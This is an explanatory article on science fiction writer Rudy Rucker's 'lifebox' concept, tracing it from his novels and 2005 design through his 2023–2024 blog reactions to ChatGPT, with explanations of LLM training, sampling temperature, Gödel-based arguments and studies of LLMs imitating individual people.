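# Rudy Rucker on ChatGPT, large language models and the lifebox

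## The lifebox before ChatGPT, 1979 to 2022

Rudy Rucker is an American science fiction writer, mathematician and retired computer science professor. Since the 1980s he has written about the lifebox, his word for a large store of one person's words and memories, with software that lets other people converse with it. A grandchild could ask a dead grandfather's lifebox questions and get answers in something like his voice. Rucker uses "software immortality" for a stronger hope, that a personality might continue as a running program after the body dies. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he began to ask on his blog whether such programs were becoming lifeboxes, whether they think, and whether they can write as well as he does.

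Rucker grew up in Louisville, Kentucky, wanting to be a novelist, and took a doctorate at Rutgers University with a thesis on mathematical logic. According to his *Pisa Talk* (2019), a lecture he gave in Italy, he taught mathematics until he was forty and then moved to California to teach computer science at San Jose State University. The biographical article *Rudy Rucker* dates that post to 1986–2004, and his job programming cellular automata for John Walker of the software company Autodesk to 1988–1992. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. Rucker has published about forty books, including popular accounts of infinity and the fourth dimension. His best-known novels are the four Ware books. The first, *Software*, won the first Philip K. Dick Award, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Rucker, Rudy*.

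### What a large language model is

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a very large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and an enormous collection of writing. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If it gave the one that actually came next a probability p, the penalty is −log p, or about 0.7 for an even chance and 4.6 for one chance in a hundred. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this through trillions of fragments. To write, the finished model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again.

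At this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. People write sample answers and rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and the training adjusts the model's weights to favor the kind of answer people preferred.

An LLM trained this way stores what it has learned about a subject across its weights and has no documents to look up, although it can recite some passages that appeared often in its training data. Looking up stored passages to answer a question is a different technique, called retrieval, and many chatbots now combine an LLM with it. Rucker's working plans for a lifebox relied on retrieval until at least 2016.

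### The lifebox in fiction, 1982 to 1999

Rucker wrote *Software* in 1980, at the end of a research stay in Heidelberg, and Ace Books published it in 1982. Its hero, Cobb Anderson, is a computer scientist who once gave robots free will. The robots, called boppers, have since moved to the Moon, where the cold suits their superconducting circuits. Anderson is old and poor and lives in Florida. According to a plot summary from Stanford University (2010), he is scraping together money for an artificial heart when a robot offers him immortality.

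The boppers keep their promise by eating Anderson's brain. They analyse the tissue, extract the pattern of his mind and run it on a computer that controls a robot body. The computer is too big to fit inside the body and needs constant cooling, so it follows him in an ice-cream truck. Anderson wakes with his memories and opinions intact, and kicks a hole in the bathroom door before he works out that his mind is in the truck.

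In *All the Interviews* (2019), Rucker separates two ideas in the novel. One, which he dates to 1979, is that robots able to build copies of themselves could evolve minds if people left them alone on the Moon. The other is that a human personality is software, which someone could copy onto a robot. He also says he modelled Anderson closely on his father, whose character changed after coronary bypass surgery, almost as if he had a new body. Rucker writes about his own life and adds the devices of science fiction, a method he calls transrealism.

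The idea of personality as software also had a philosophical source. During the 1970s Rucker talked about minds and machines with the logician Kurt Gödel in Princeton. By their last telephone call, in March 1977, he had come to think that if a machine could mimic all of a person's behaviour, internal and external, there would be nothing left to add. On this view, body and brain are hardware, while habits, knowledge and self-image are software. The argument depends heavily on the word "internal", because anyone who grants a machine all of a person's inner behaviour has already granted most of the conclusion.

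The novel presents the idea with less certainty than the theory does. Weidenbaum (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)*, reads it as a book about embodiment as the essence of life. Evidence for this appears on nearly every page. For example, Anderson's first act as an immortal is to lose his temper and put his foot through something. Rucker's later blog posts return to the need for a body.

*Software* has no lifebox. The word came four years later, in "Soft Death", a story in the September 1986 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. In *Digital Immortality Again*, Rucker (2011) says that he coined it there; by 2024 he says only that he thinks he did. In the story, Doug Leckesh signs up with a company that promises immortality, and a technician hands him a box the size of a cigarette pack with a microphone and a speaker. Leckesh protests that he is no writer. The box asks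 which machines he first remembers. He mentions the television and his mother's vacuum cleaner, which spoiled the picture during Saturday cartoons. The box leaves the vacuum cleaner for later and asks what he liked about Bugs Bunny. Its stated purpose is to build a network among the concepts that matter to him. He carries it everywhere for two weeks and enjoys himself more than he has in years.

So an interview had replaced brain surgery. *Saucer Wisdom* (1999), a novel written as a report on flying saucers, describes what happens after the owner dies. An old man named Ned paces his back yard, talking to his lifebox through a headset. Later his grandchildren play with a copy of it. They call it Grandpa and tease it. When the girl asks a rude question about his dates, the box replies that she is too young to hear about that and goes back to talking about the car. The joke depends on a device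 that can guess its questioner's age and decide to change the subject, which is more than Rucker's practical design could do.

### The design of 2005

*The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (2005) is a long nonfiction book about computation. Kirkus Reviews traces two of its premises to the physicist and programmer Stephen Wolfram: that everything is ultimately a computation, and that nobody can foresee the results of complex natural computations from the data. The lifebox is a more modest part of the book. In the relevant pages, which Rucker reprinted in a January 2024 blog post, he first gives up on copying a brain, because it is not digital and its information lies in the shapes of its cells and connections, in shifting chemical balances and in passing electrical currents. He then proposes a "much weaker form" of copying, which keeps only the memories and the connections among them.

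The first step is an interview much like the one in "Soft Death". The lifebox prompts its owner to tell stories, and simple language software sorts the anecdotes and asks follow-up questions. The answers go into a database of facts and tales, connected by links like those on a web page. The owner makes some links by hand. The software infers others from the flow of the conversation and adds more wherever the same words appear in two places.

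A visitor then types or speaks a question. The software finds trigger words in it, searches the database for them and returns the matching material. The visitor can follow the links or ask something else. Rucker expected this to give "a reasonably good impression" of talking with the owner. He thought the hardware nearly existed, since pocket devices already held gigabytes, and that a consumer product was not many years away.

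Two claims in these pages matter for everything he wrote later. One is that the links carry a person's sensibility, by which he means the "characteristic way of jumping from one thought to the next". In a draft column, *Web Mind #3*, Rucker (2000) had already suggested that an author's collected works are an attempt to model a mind but lack the structure of links. The idea is attractive, and Rucker has reasons to like it as the writer of forty books, but he offers no test of it, and his own design raises some difficulty for it. If software links two passages because both contain the word "vacuum", the link doesn't show how their owner thinks. Only links that the owner makes by hand, or that follow the turns of his talk, could carry his sensibility, and making links by hand is laborious.

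The other claim is that a lifebox "doesn't pretend to be an intelligent program" and shouldn't be expected to reason about a problem. This kept the project within reach of the technology of 2005. It also set a low bar, because a device that only retrieves what its owner once said can be a good likeness without producing any new ideas. Rucker (2005) did argue, in a lecture on the book, that a computer program can be conscious and that one will be within a hundred years, but the lifebox did not require a conscious program.

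### A search page and a boarding house

Rucker put a first version of his own lifebox online in December 2010, after meeting Bruce and Sue Wilcox, whose chatbot Suzette had just won that year's Loebner Prize for passing as human in conversation. In *Making a Lifebox*, an updated account of the project, Rucker (2016) describes building a lifebox by collecting all of a person's recorded words and images, searching them in real time for pieces that match a question, and using rules of syntax to join the pieces into an answer. He says he usually answers questions this way himself, by finding vaguely related snippets and sticking them together. He adds that AI is "not in the picture here at all".

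The page he built, "Rudy's Lifebox", does only part of this. It is a Google search box restricted to his own website, and it returns a list of links without joining them up. In *Rudy's Lifebox*, Rucker admits that advertisements come first, some results appear several times, and a link into a long PDF often leads to the first page, so the reader has to search again. The page works because he has put so much of his writing online. He found it useful as an aid to a fading memory, though he noted that it would not write the next chapter of his own novel. In one example, he typed in a few words about wasting time and recovered a half-forgotten line from a novel he loves.

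By the 2019 Pisa lecture, the lifebox had gained a third layer besides the familiar data and search, "a veneer of AI" in the form of an evolving neural net. Rucker told the audience that Alan Turing had proved it impossible to write a human-level AI by hand, but that people could evolve one with neural nets without knowing how it worked. Turing's 1936 theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will ever stop, and he did not prove that a human-level AI can't be written by hand. Rucker's forecast was more accurate, since training did turn out to be the way to fluent conversation, and the people who train these networks still only partly understand how they work.

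In *Juicy Ghosts*, his last novel before ChatGPT, Rucker considers who would own the computers that store people's lifeboxes. *Notes for Juicy Ghosts* (2021) records that he began the book in January 2019 and finished it in March 2021. In *New Story. Where Does Your Lifebox Live?* (2020), he explained that a company named Skyhive stores the lifeboxes and charges rent. If a dead person's estate cannot pay, Skyhive puts the lifebox to work on computing tasks or as the pilot of a messenger drone. A rebel hacker, Gee Willikers, runs an independent server so that his lifeboxes need not be "slaves of large corporations".

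In one scene Mary, who has just died, wakes in a bare virtual room, where she is offered copies of her old furniture and asked to fill in a short survey. Another resident tells her that her free trial lasts a year and that the licence agreement is a hundred million words long. Workers are already climbing into a virtual truck for the day's jobs, which include ant herding and work involving spam. Mary escapes when a device on the neck of a cloned body connects her to it. Rucker calls a lifebox linked to a living body a juicy ghost. Mary also plans, worries and gets angry, so the lifebox in his fiction was by now much more than the search engine of 2005.

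### Who thought of it first

In the January 2024 post, Rucker demands credit. He complains that popular articles on digital immortality seldom mention him, and he quotes his own work at length to build a case. *The New York Times Magazine* had mentioned him in passing in January 2011, which pleased him. How much he claims varies. In Pisa he said of copying a mind into a robot, "I was the first one to write about it." In 2024 he says he was one of the very first to talk about software immortality, concedes that there was earlier science fiction about it, and narrows his claim to having written about it in a "semi-realistic way that matches our current technology". Yet he ends the post by saying he was first. The stronger claim still circulates. ArmadilloCon's *Cyberpunk Special Guest Rudy Rucker*, a biography for a 2026 convention, calls *Software* the very first work to move a human personality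 to a bot, and misdates the novel to 2020.

This is wrong as a claim about mind uploading, the copying of a personality into a computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* entry lists examples going back to 1943, though some fit that definition only loosely. In the earliest, by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, a computer takes on a dead man's despair but not his full personality, and in Charles L. Harness's *The Ring of Ritornel* (1968) the machine receives pieces of brain. But Frederik Pohl's "The Schematic Man", in which the protagonist encodes himself as a computer program, ran in *Playboy* in January 1969, eleven years before Rucker wrote *Software*. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in Pisa that in 1980 the soul as software was "an unheard of thought".

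John Sladek's novel *The Müller-Fokker Effect* (1970) is nearly as close. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sladek, John T* entry describes a man whose character is accidentally stored on computer tape, after which several copies of him get loose and cause absurd trouble. One of Rucker's readers mentioned the book in a comment under the 2024 post. Judging by the encyclopedia's description, *Software* added the arrangement in which the mind passes as pure information to a computer that operates a robot body from outside. Rucker now compares the ice-cream truck to running the software in the cloud, which is fair, though he could only make that comparison afterwards.

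Rucker's claim to the lifebox is much stronger. None of the earlier stories, as the encyclopedia describes them, has a cheap gadget that interviews an ordinary person, links the anecdotes and lets the grandchildren ask questions. Rucker published the interview idea in 1986 and added the grandchildren in 1999. The first papers on MyLifeBits, Microsoft's project to record everything in one person's life, appeared in 2002. Two years after Rucker's book, the philosopher Eric Steinhart published a similar design in *Survival as a Digital Ghost* (2007). He divides a "digital ghost" into a diary, which holds the records of a life, and an animator, which at its weakest is just a conversational interface to the diary. A ghost with that weakest animator is more or less the lifebox. Steinhart, who took the name "ghost" from a William Gibson novel, also sketched far more ambitious versions, up to a simulation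 of the whole body. For 2026 he pictured a ghost brain that reasons with symbols at a nearly human level, and that its owner tunes by playing through scenes such as shopping for groceries. In those years, neither he nor Rucker expected the conversation to come from a network trained on other people's writing.

Sladek also hoped "to write a novel in collaboration with a computer", according to the jacket of his 1970 novel, which BingeBooks quotes. The jacket describes this as his part in helping machines take over the arts and sciences and leave people free for important things, like extracting square roots.

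## Rucker's first responses to ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rucker didn't mention it eleven days later in *Painting A Lot. Family* (2022), where he wrote about his new paintings and his grandchildren. That October, a friend had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make variations on one of his paintings. Rucker didn't want to copy any of them. He thought they stimulated his mind a little, but less than the light on the screen door by his laundry room did.

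Rucker's wife Sylvia died on 6 January 2023, and for some months he wrote mostly about her. His first long comment on ChatGPT came on 12 May 2023 in *Shirley Interview* (Rucker, 2023), where he answered emailed questions from the novelist John Shirley, a friend from their early cyberpunk days. He told Shirley that a convincing lifebox was almost within reach. It needed a well-indexed store of data, a chatbot that builds answers by searching the store, and some extra AI to smooth the joins and remember earlier conversations. He thought ChatGPT was starting to do pretty much this. The description fits his old design better than it fits the ChatGPT of that spring, which ordinarily generated answers from its weights without searching anything. He also said the lifebox first appeared in *Software*, which dates it four years too early.

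In September he described a lifebox that needs no machine. Rucker reasoned that a human brain is the best computer for simulating a human, and that his own could simulate Sylvia because 55 years of marriage had given him an immense database on her. A programmer friend asked why he called that a simulation and not simply Sylvia. A woman in his grief group said her husband would always be alive in her heart, and Rucker, who revised the post in 2025, thought that was the warmer way to put it.

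### Gödel and the mind nobody can write

When Shirley asked which of his predictions had come true, Rucker named the lifebox and his prediction that powerful AI would have to evolve because nobody can write it from the ground up. He said the second prediction came from Gödel and "drops out of" the incompleteness theorem of 1931. The self-copying robots of *Software* end up with programs too tangled for anyone to analyse. In *The Hacker and the Ants*, which he wrote in 1993, simulated robots evolve at high speed in virtual suburban homes that become harsher as the robots improve. Rucker said, "When it comes to AI, if you can understand it, it's wrong," and he thought ChatGPT had a chance at a mind because its network was tangled in the same way.

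Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed lists of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. His second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

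Applying this to artificial minds takes several more steps. Suppose a program M prints exactly those statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians could ever establish with certainty, and somebody understands M well enough to be certain that everything it prints is true. That person is then also certain that M is consistent. M's consistency can be coded as a statement of arithmetic, so M should print it, but by Gödel's second theorem it can't. So if a program equals us in mathematics, we can't be certain that it is sound. Gödel allowed that people might one day find such a machine by experiment, without ever being able to prove that they had found it. Rucker's novel about evolving robots more or less dramatizes this possibility.

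This is a good argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rucker draws. Nobody can prove that M never errs, but programmers usually write programs without such a proof. The theorem doesn't rule out someone typing out a human-level mind by luck or with partial understanding, and somebody could also have typed a program that evolved. The argument also assumes that human mathematicians are collectively consistent, and it applies to a machine that matches them in arithmetic, which is an odd requirement for a chatbot. In the December dialogue with Walker, Rucker based the same claim on Turing's theorem, as he had in Pisa, which leaves the same gap.

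As a forecast the idea held up, since nobody writes an LLM's weights by hand. Rucker calls the training "simulated evolution", which is looser than it sounds. Evolution keeps a population of candidates, varies them at random and breeds from the winners. LLM training adjusts a single network, and calculus supplies the direction of each adjustment. (By June 2026 Rucker had decided that evolution was too slow for the job.)

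In January 2024, Rucker went further in *ChatGPT Writing. "Skinks in Rubber Flight"*, claiming that nobody can understand the individual weights and that Gödel proved around 1930 that understanding them is impossible "even in principle" (Rucker, 2024). Gödel did not prove this. The weights are a finite list of numbers, and calculating the odds on the next word from a passage takes a fixed number of steps. Researchers can investigate what a given weight contributes by experiment, much as they do with a nerve cell, without needing a consistency proof. Limits like Gödel's and Turing's apply only to much broader goals, such as finding a method that settles every question about what any program would do if it ran forever with unlimited memory.

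Meanwhile, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have learned quite a lot. Much of their work concerns neurons, the units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and pass on a result. Some neurons respond mainly to one concept, while others respond to several unrelated ones and mean little on their own. Researchers can often separate these concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activity of many neurons into features that tend to be easier to interpret.

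None of this lets anyone read a model the way a programmer reads code. A neuron has many weights, and knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons all work together. In practice, Rucker was right in 2024 that nobody could say what most of the weights meant, and he may remain right about individual weights for a long time. But the obstacle is the size of the network, and progress against it is logically possible. His slogan is less defensible, because working out what a network's neurons do doesn't make the network less intelligent.

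### Temperature

The second post of 2023, *"The Roaring Twenties"* (Rucker, 2023), is a dialogue with John Walker, the Autodesk co-founder who had once hired Rucker. Rucker asked most of the questions and Walker, whose name for the decade gave the post its title, explained. In 2017 Walker had calculated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, machines would be 32 times more powerful after ten, and he expected that this added power alone would solve many problems that people assumed only a human could. ChatGPT looked to him like an example. In 1987 he had programmed a neural network with 42 neurons and 1,764 connections on a Commodore 64 home computer. It could remember about three letters. When he taught it A, T and Z and then typed an I, it identified the letter as a T. He said that "something magic happens" somewhere between a network of that size and one with hundreds of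 billions of connections.

Rucker wondered whether ChatGPT was very different from Eliza, an early chatbot that inserted the user's own words into a psychotherapist's stock sentences. Walker answered that ChatGPT has no such templates. It picks each fragment of text from the network's list of likely ones, often but not always choosing the most likely. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one.

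The network gives each possible fragment i a score z_i. The program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the fragments. For three fragments with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out like this:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
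| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The lower the temperature, the more strongly the program favours the most likely fragment. At zero the formula doesn't work, so the program always picks the most likely fragment.

T = 2 does more harm in a real model than in the example with three candidates, because a real model chooses among tens of thousands or more. Nearly all of them are absurd at any given point, and their small chances add up. Suppose one sensible fragment scores 15 points above each of 100,000 bad ones. The program picks the sensible one about 97% of the time at T = 1, but less than 2% of the time at T = 2. Each bad pick becomes part of the text the model has to continue, which makes the next step harder.

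Rucker expected ChatGPT to sound like a press release from a deeply unintelligent politician at temperature 0 and like the ravings of a madman at 2. He had naïvely hoped that somewhere around 0.75 it might be a clever and original talker. He couldn't find satisfying examples online, so he asked Walker to generate some. ChatGPT didn't let ordinary users change the temperature, but with what he called "fairly extreme effort" Walker got answers to one question, "What is the meaning of life?", at six temperatures.

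At a temperature of 0, the model wrote that the meaning of life is subjective, and that some people pursue happiness while others look for knowledge or try to help. At 0.5 it wrote almost the same thing. At 1 it still wrote smoothly and concluded that each of us may have to discover the meaning for ourselves. The English began to break down at 1.5, with "affectionate endowments" and "seeking PHI subjectivities" among the possible purposes of life. At 1.75 a sentence that started normally turned into "theories skate edge flooding into a writer who Uncle His", and then into stray symbols. At 2 the output was almost entirely scraps of words, punctuation and what looks like computer code.

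Rucker got the mad gibberish he had expected, but not the clever talk he had hoped to find in the middle of the dial, and he gave up that hope. He said he liked the gibberish best, because a reader has to fill in the sense and the answer then feels more personal. He concluded, "Genius isn't just a matter of dialing up a single linear parameter", and he expected really sophisticated writing to need layers of processing that nobody had yet invented.

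Walker printed one shortened answer per setting, all to the same question, so this is more a demonstration than an experiment. Still, I would be surprised if a larger trial had supported the hope.

Raising the temperature loosens every choice by the same rule, including commas and verb endings, whereas a witty sentence needs one unexpected word in an otherwise orderly setting. Rucker's explanation for bland output is less convincing. He blames the most probable words, but which words are probable depends on the prompt and the training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT towards answers that people rated highly, so a careful survey of opinions is a natural response to a question about the meaning of life.

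### Likely words and long computations

Walker answered the complaint that a chatbot only predicts the next word by suggesting that maybe people do the same, "just picking the most likely word" from all the language they have taken in, and now and then choosing a less probable one, "especially when we're feeling hot". He thought of the brain as largely a big, parallel, not very accurate pattern matcher. Rucker had already unintentionally given this idea some support. Turing proposed that we might credit a computer with human-level intelligence if talking to it felt the same as talking to a person. Rucker thought this test was easier than it looks, because people in conversation say what they already wanted to say rather than sticking closely to what someone has just asked them.

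Rucker didn't like where Walker's argument was leading, though. He said he'd like to think people have access to the Muse, or to full-body feelings and empathy, and that a "studious parrot program" might not manage the full range. He then borrowed Wolfram's argument that some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that even if the rules are simple and fully determined, the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. Rucker's example is a set of balls on an idealised billiard table, whose positions after a few days look random to anyone who hasn't followed each collision. He says writing a novel is similar, because he never knows exactly where he is going and has to work through it a step at a time, for years, with his system "running full-bore".

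If that is right, nobody can predict his next novel by a shortcut, but a machine might still write one as good. An LLM also has to produce its text step by step, and its makers can only find out what it will write by running it, so irreducibility gives Rucker no advantage over the machine. His point about selection is better. Someone who wants to breed a good novel-writing program has to sort the good candidates from the bad, and he saw no quick way of doing it. Comparing two chatbot answers takes minutes, while comparing two novels takes days, so useful feedback on novels is slow and expensive. But a model starts with the results of the years that earlier novelists spent computing, because it learns from their books, and Walker had pointed out that it trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

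The layers Rucker thought were missing might have something to do with planning. Walker announced the exchange on his web forum in *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties*. A commenter there noted that an LLM has long-term memory in its weights and short-term memory in the current conversation, but not much in between, "where plans and goals live". This complaint is more specific than the lack of a Muse, and engineers can work on it. Rucker ended instead with an argument about the body, which he would return to, and with the impression that real life has "a lot more than computation going for it".

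### Whirlpools and Damasio's recipe

Rucker had taken a more favourable view of machines when talking to Shirley seven months earlier. He had read Wolfram's long essay on how ChatGPT works, and it suggested to him that intelligent thought may be a common process that complex systems fall into naturally. Nature repeats certain shapes, and Rucker's favourite is the paired scroll, which he sees in milk swirling into coffee, smoke rings, mushroom caps and germinating seeds. He thought minds might be another such form, arising "with no effort at all—like whirlpools in a flowing stream".

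That phrase annoyed people. In the discussion under Boing Boing's *Author Rudy Rucker says bots doing your job might be a blessing*, one reader suspected that the effortless method takes millions or billions of years, and that anyone who wants a mind within decades has to work very hard for it. This seems fair about ChatGPT, because an LLM needs an enormous quantity of writing by people, who already have minds, whereas a whirlpool needs only moving water. Another reader defended Rucker, taking him to mean only that intelligence arises naturally in the universe, which is easier to defend but has much less to do with chatbots.

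In the same interview, Rucker says Wolfram has "pretty well established" that natural phenomena are as computationally complex as human minds, and he adds that we now need to learn how to talk to rocks. If rocks do have minds, it matters little whether ChatGPT has one. But Wolfram's principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, equal complexity doesn't establish consciousness.

When Shirley asked directly whether an AI can be conscious, Rucker said yes and gave instructions. He credits them to the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described the technique in the 1990s:

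1. The AI keeps up a running mental movie that contains an image of itself and images of some objects in the world.
2. It notes its own interactions with those objects.
3. It rates the interactions, and these ratings are its feelings.
4. It forms a second image of itself, this time as something that is having those feelings.

On this account, consciousness is the last step, watching oneself have feelings about the world. The recipe is much more definite than most talk on the subject. A programmer could follow it in an afternoon by giving a character in a simple video game a picture of itself, a score for each thing it bumps into, and a record of itself receiving the scores. Few people would think the character felt anything. Either the recipe needs much richer ingredients than Rucker lists, or step 3 assumes what it ought to explain by calling a number a feeling. Rucker's summary omits Damasio's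 answer to this, that feelings begin when the brain monitors a living body with something to lose. Rucker brings the body back a moment later with his juicy ghosts, but as an extra that some researchers think necessary. He also introduces the recipe as a way to "emulate a simple version of consciousness", a weaker claim than the one he ends with, and he doesn't say whether ChatGPT meets any of the four conditions.

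### The singularity, fear and jobs

Shirley also asked about the technological singularity, an idea that the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had brought into discussion in the early 1990s. In this scenario, smart programs design smarter ones, which design still smarter ones, and machine intelligence grows explosively. Rucker called this tidy but said it probably wouldn't happen like that. Smart AIs "might not want to design better AIs", he said, since there is more to life than intelligence. He admitted envying Ray Kurzweil's success with popular books on the singularity, and said he wrote his novel *Postsingular* partly as a rebuke. Whatever happens, he expected people to go on laughing, eating and having sex like the peasants in a Bruegel painting.

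Rucker's objection holds for an AI that picks its own projects, but Vinge's loop doesn't require such an AI. If a company tells a capable program to design a better one, the program only has to follow the instruction, regardless of any preferences it might have. Rucker seems to have been picturing a robot with a will of its own, the kind he had been writing about for forty years.

Rucker briskly dismissed fears about ChatGPT. "Fear of what?" he asked, and he brushed aside hoaxes and scams on the web. He called the issue of jobs tricky. He suggested letting a bot do whatever part of your job it can, because that is probably the part you don't enjoy, and keeping the rest, which is talking to people and being human. In his view, a shop clerk gets paid for hanging around with the customers, as a kind of host.

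Boing Boing's readers criticized this more harshly than the whirlpools. One wrote that optimists take too much for granted, since the remaining work may not be work the person likes or does well, it may pay less once there is less demand for the worker, and the savings may go to the owners of capital as profit instead of reaching customers as lower prices. Another wrote that many people in Britain already couldn't afford anything. A third, who liked Rucker's novels, attributed his cheerfulness partly to a background of middle-class academic privilege. The remark about his background doesn't refute his argument, but the first reader did find a gap in it. Rucker explains which tasks will be left for people, but not why an employer would go on paying a full wage for them. The clerk's employer could hire fewer clerks. Rucker had taken a colder view in *Juicy Ghosts*, where the company that owns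 the computers makes the dead work to cover their rent.

The theory fitted Rucker's own trade badly, since writing isn't the dull part of a novelist's work. In May he wasn't worried. He called ChatGPT's prose "obvious, cheesy, and even lamentable", and said a bot that wrote fiction as good as his was "not happening soon". In December Walker asked ChatGPT for the first two paragraphs of a story about self-driving cars that become self-aware. It wrote about a sleepy owner named Jerry whose car takes him to a donut shop without asking. Rucker thought the result was almost publishable, and said it made him uneasy. He added that science fiction magazines were already receiving piles of stories like it, and that an experienced editor could still pick them out, but only by reading them or trying to.

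## January 2024: comparing ChatGPT with the lifebox and testing it on a novel

Rucker compared ChatGPT with the lifebox in *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* (Rucker, 2024), published on 8 January 2024, nine days before he tried the program on his own fiction. The lifebox starts as a large database of what a person said, wrote and did, and then gets an interface so that other people can talk to it. After that, Rucker wants it to "begin generating original material". To him, LLMs seemed to be making this happen, or at least getting a step closer.

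The 2005 design matched trigger words in a question to passages the lifebox's owner had recorded, and it did not generate original material. If a granddaughter asked a dead man's lifebox about electric bicycles, which he had never mentioned, the 2005 device would return nothing, or perhaps a story about some other bicycle, and she would know that he had said whatever she heard. An LLM could nearly always produce an answer, but it would compose it from weights trained on the writing of millions of people, so the opinion in it might never have been his.

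### Learning one person's pattern

Rucker reprinted the 2005 pages with a new note in brackets. He wrote that, as of 2023, nobody needs to interview the owner, because a neural net can examine everything the person has written or said and find weights that match how that person arranges words. He calls this "unsupervised learning", meaning that nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself supplies the right answers.

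Training a network to continue someone's sentences suits Rucker's theory of sensibility better than links did, because it trains the network on that person's jumps from one thought to the next.

One person writes too little to train an LLM from scratch. Forty books come to a few million words, and an LLM needs trillions to become fluent. Developers therefore fine-tune a model already trained on many people's writing by training it a little longer on one person's. This shifts the weights slightly towards that person's habits, but most of what the model can say about cars or marriage still comes from other people.

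Dropping the interview also has a drawback. Rucker has published so much about his life that a network could learn a lot about him without an interview. Leckesh, the man in "Soft Death", was not a writer, so a network would have had little to learn from.

Later that month a reader suggested training an LLM on Rucker's fiction, notes and journals. Rucker replied that this had already happened, because he had posted so many books and journals online that "the Great Scraper in the sky" must have processed them. He said getting Rudy's Lifebox to work was "now just a matter of some front ending". In early 2011, he had proposed making a virtual self by putting a very large amount of text online and adding a search box and a nice user interface, and he now thought only the interface was missing.

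Rucker is probably right that the scrapers took his pages. But training doesn't store them under his name, and even with a better interface, the model couldn't reliably reproduce a given page of his journals, which his search box can find.

### Walker's custom GPTs

In their December dialogue, Rucker asked Walker how to make a model take on the style and content of a particular set of documents. Walker had already built something in between, two custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose) based on his old books *The Hacker's Diet* and *The Autodesk File*. For each, he attached the book's PDF and wrote instructions in ordinary English, which took him less than an hour. He told the Autodesk one to act as an expert on the company's first ten years, search the web for anything after 1993, and talk like a business school professor or a veteran venture capitalist.

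Walker explained that the model was "purely modifying its weights" in response to the book and the instructions. This is wrong, and it contradicts his correct statement earlier in the dialogue that a GPT "does not adjust its weights as it interacts with users". An attached book reaches the model as text. If the book is short enough, the program can place all of it before the question. Otherwise, the program searches the book for relevant passages and places those before the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then predicts the next words with the same weights it uses for everyone else. If Walker had removed the PDF, the model would have lost access to the book.

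So Walker had more or less built the 2005 lifebox, using an LLM to turn the search results into conversation. In his bracketed note, Rucker describes a different system, one whose weights have changed. Walker's GPTs also didn't emulate Walker, since he had asked for a professor's voice rather than his own.

### Emulating real people

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser had already tried changing a model's weights to imitate a philosopher. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Then they asked people to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett chose correctly 51% of the time, though the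 researchers had expected 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog chose correctly 48% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

The experts chose Dennett's own answer about four times as often as the average machine answer, so their score is less impressive for the model than it sounds. The test also used only short passages of philosophy, where a model can sound like Dennett without having any of his memories.

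Within a year of Rucker's note, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) returned to the interview method in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, asking for their life stories and following up on their answers. These interviews resemble the one in "Soft Death", which takes two weeks. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into an LLM's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They did not change the model's weights.

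The resulting agents answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of opinions and behaviour. They gave the same answer as their person 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the people repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the agents scored 85% relative to the people's own consistency. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's own phrasing, the score fell only to 83%, but the survey hardly tests how someone talks.

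The agents did almost as well at predicting scores on a personality questionnaire. Their predictions correlated with people's real scores about 80% as strongly as people's own scores did when they answered again two weeks later. The figure was 66% for five economic games, where the interviews gave no significant advantage over demographic facts.

Both experiments are now out of date as measures of what the technology can do, and newer results are mixed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving an LLM each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, so most of the accuracy came from general knowledge of how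 people answer. They also checked, for each outcome, whether people who scored higher than others had twins that did too, and found an average correlation of only 0.20. This result matters more for a lifebox, because a family wants it to capture what distinguished their grandfather from other people.

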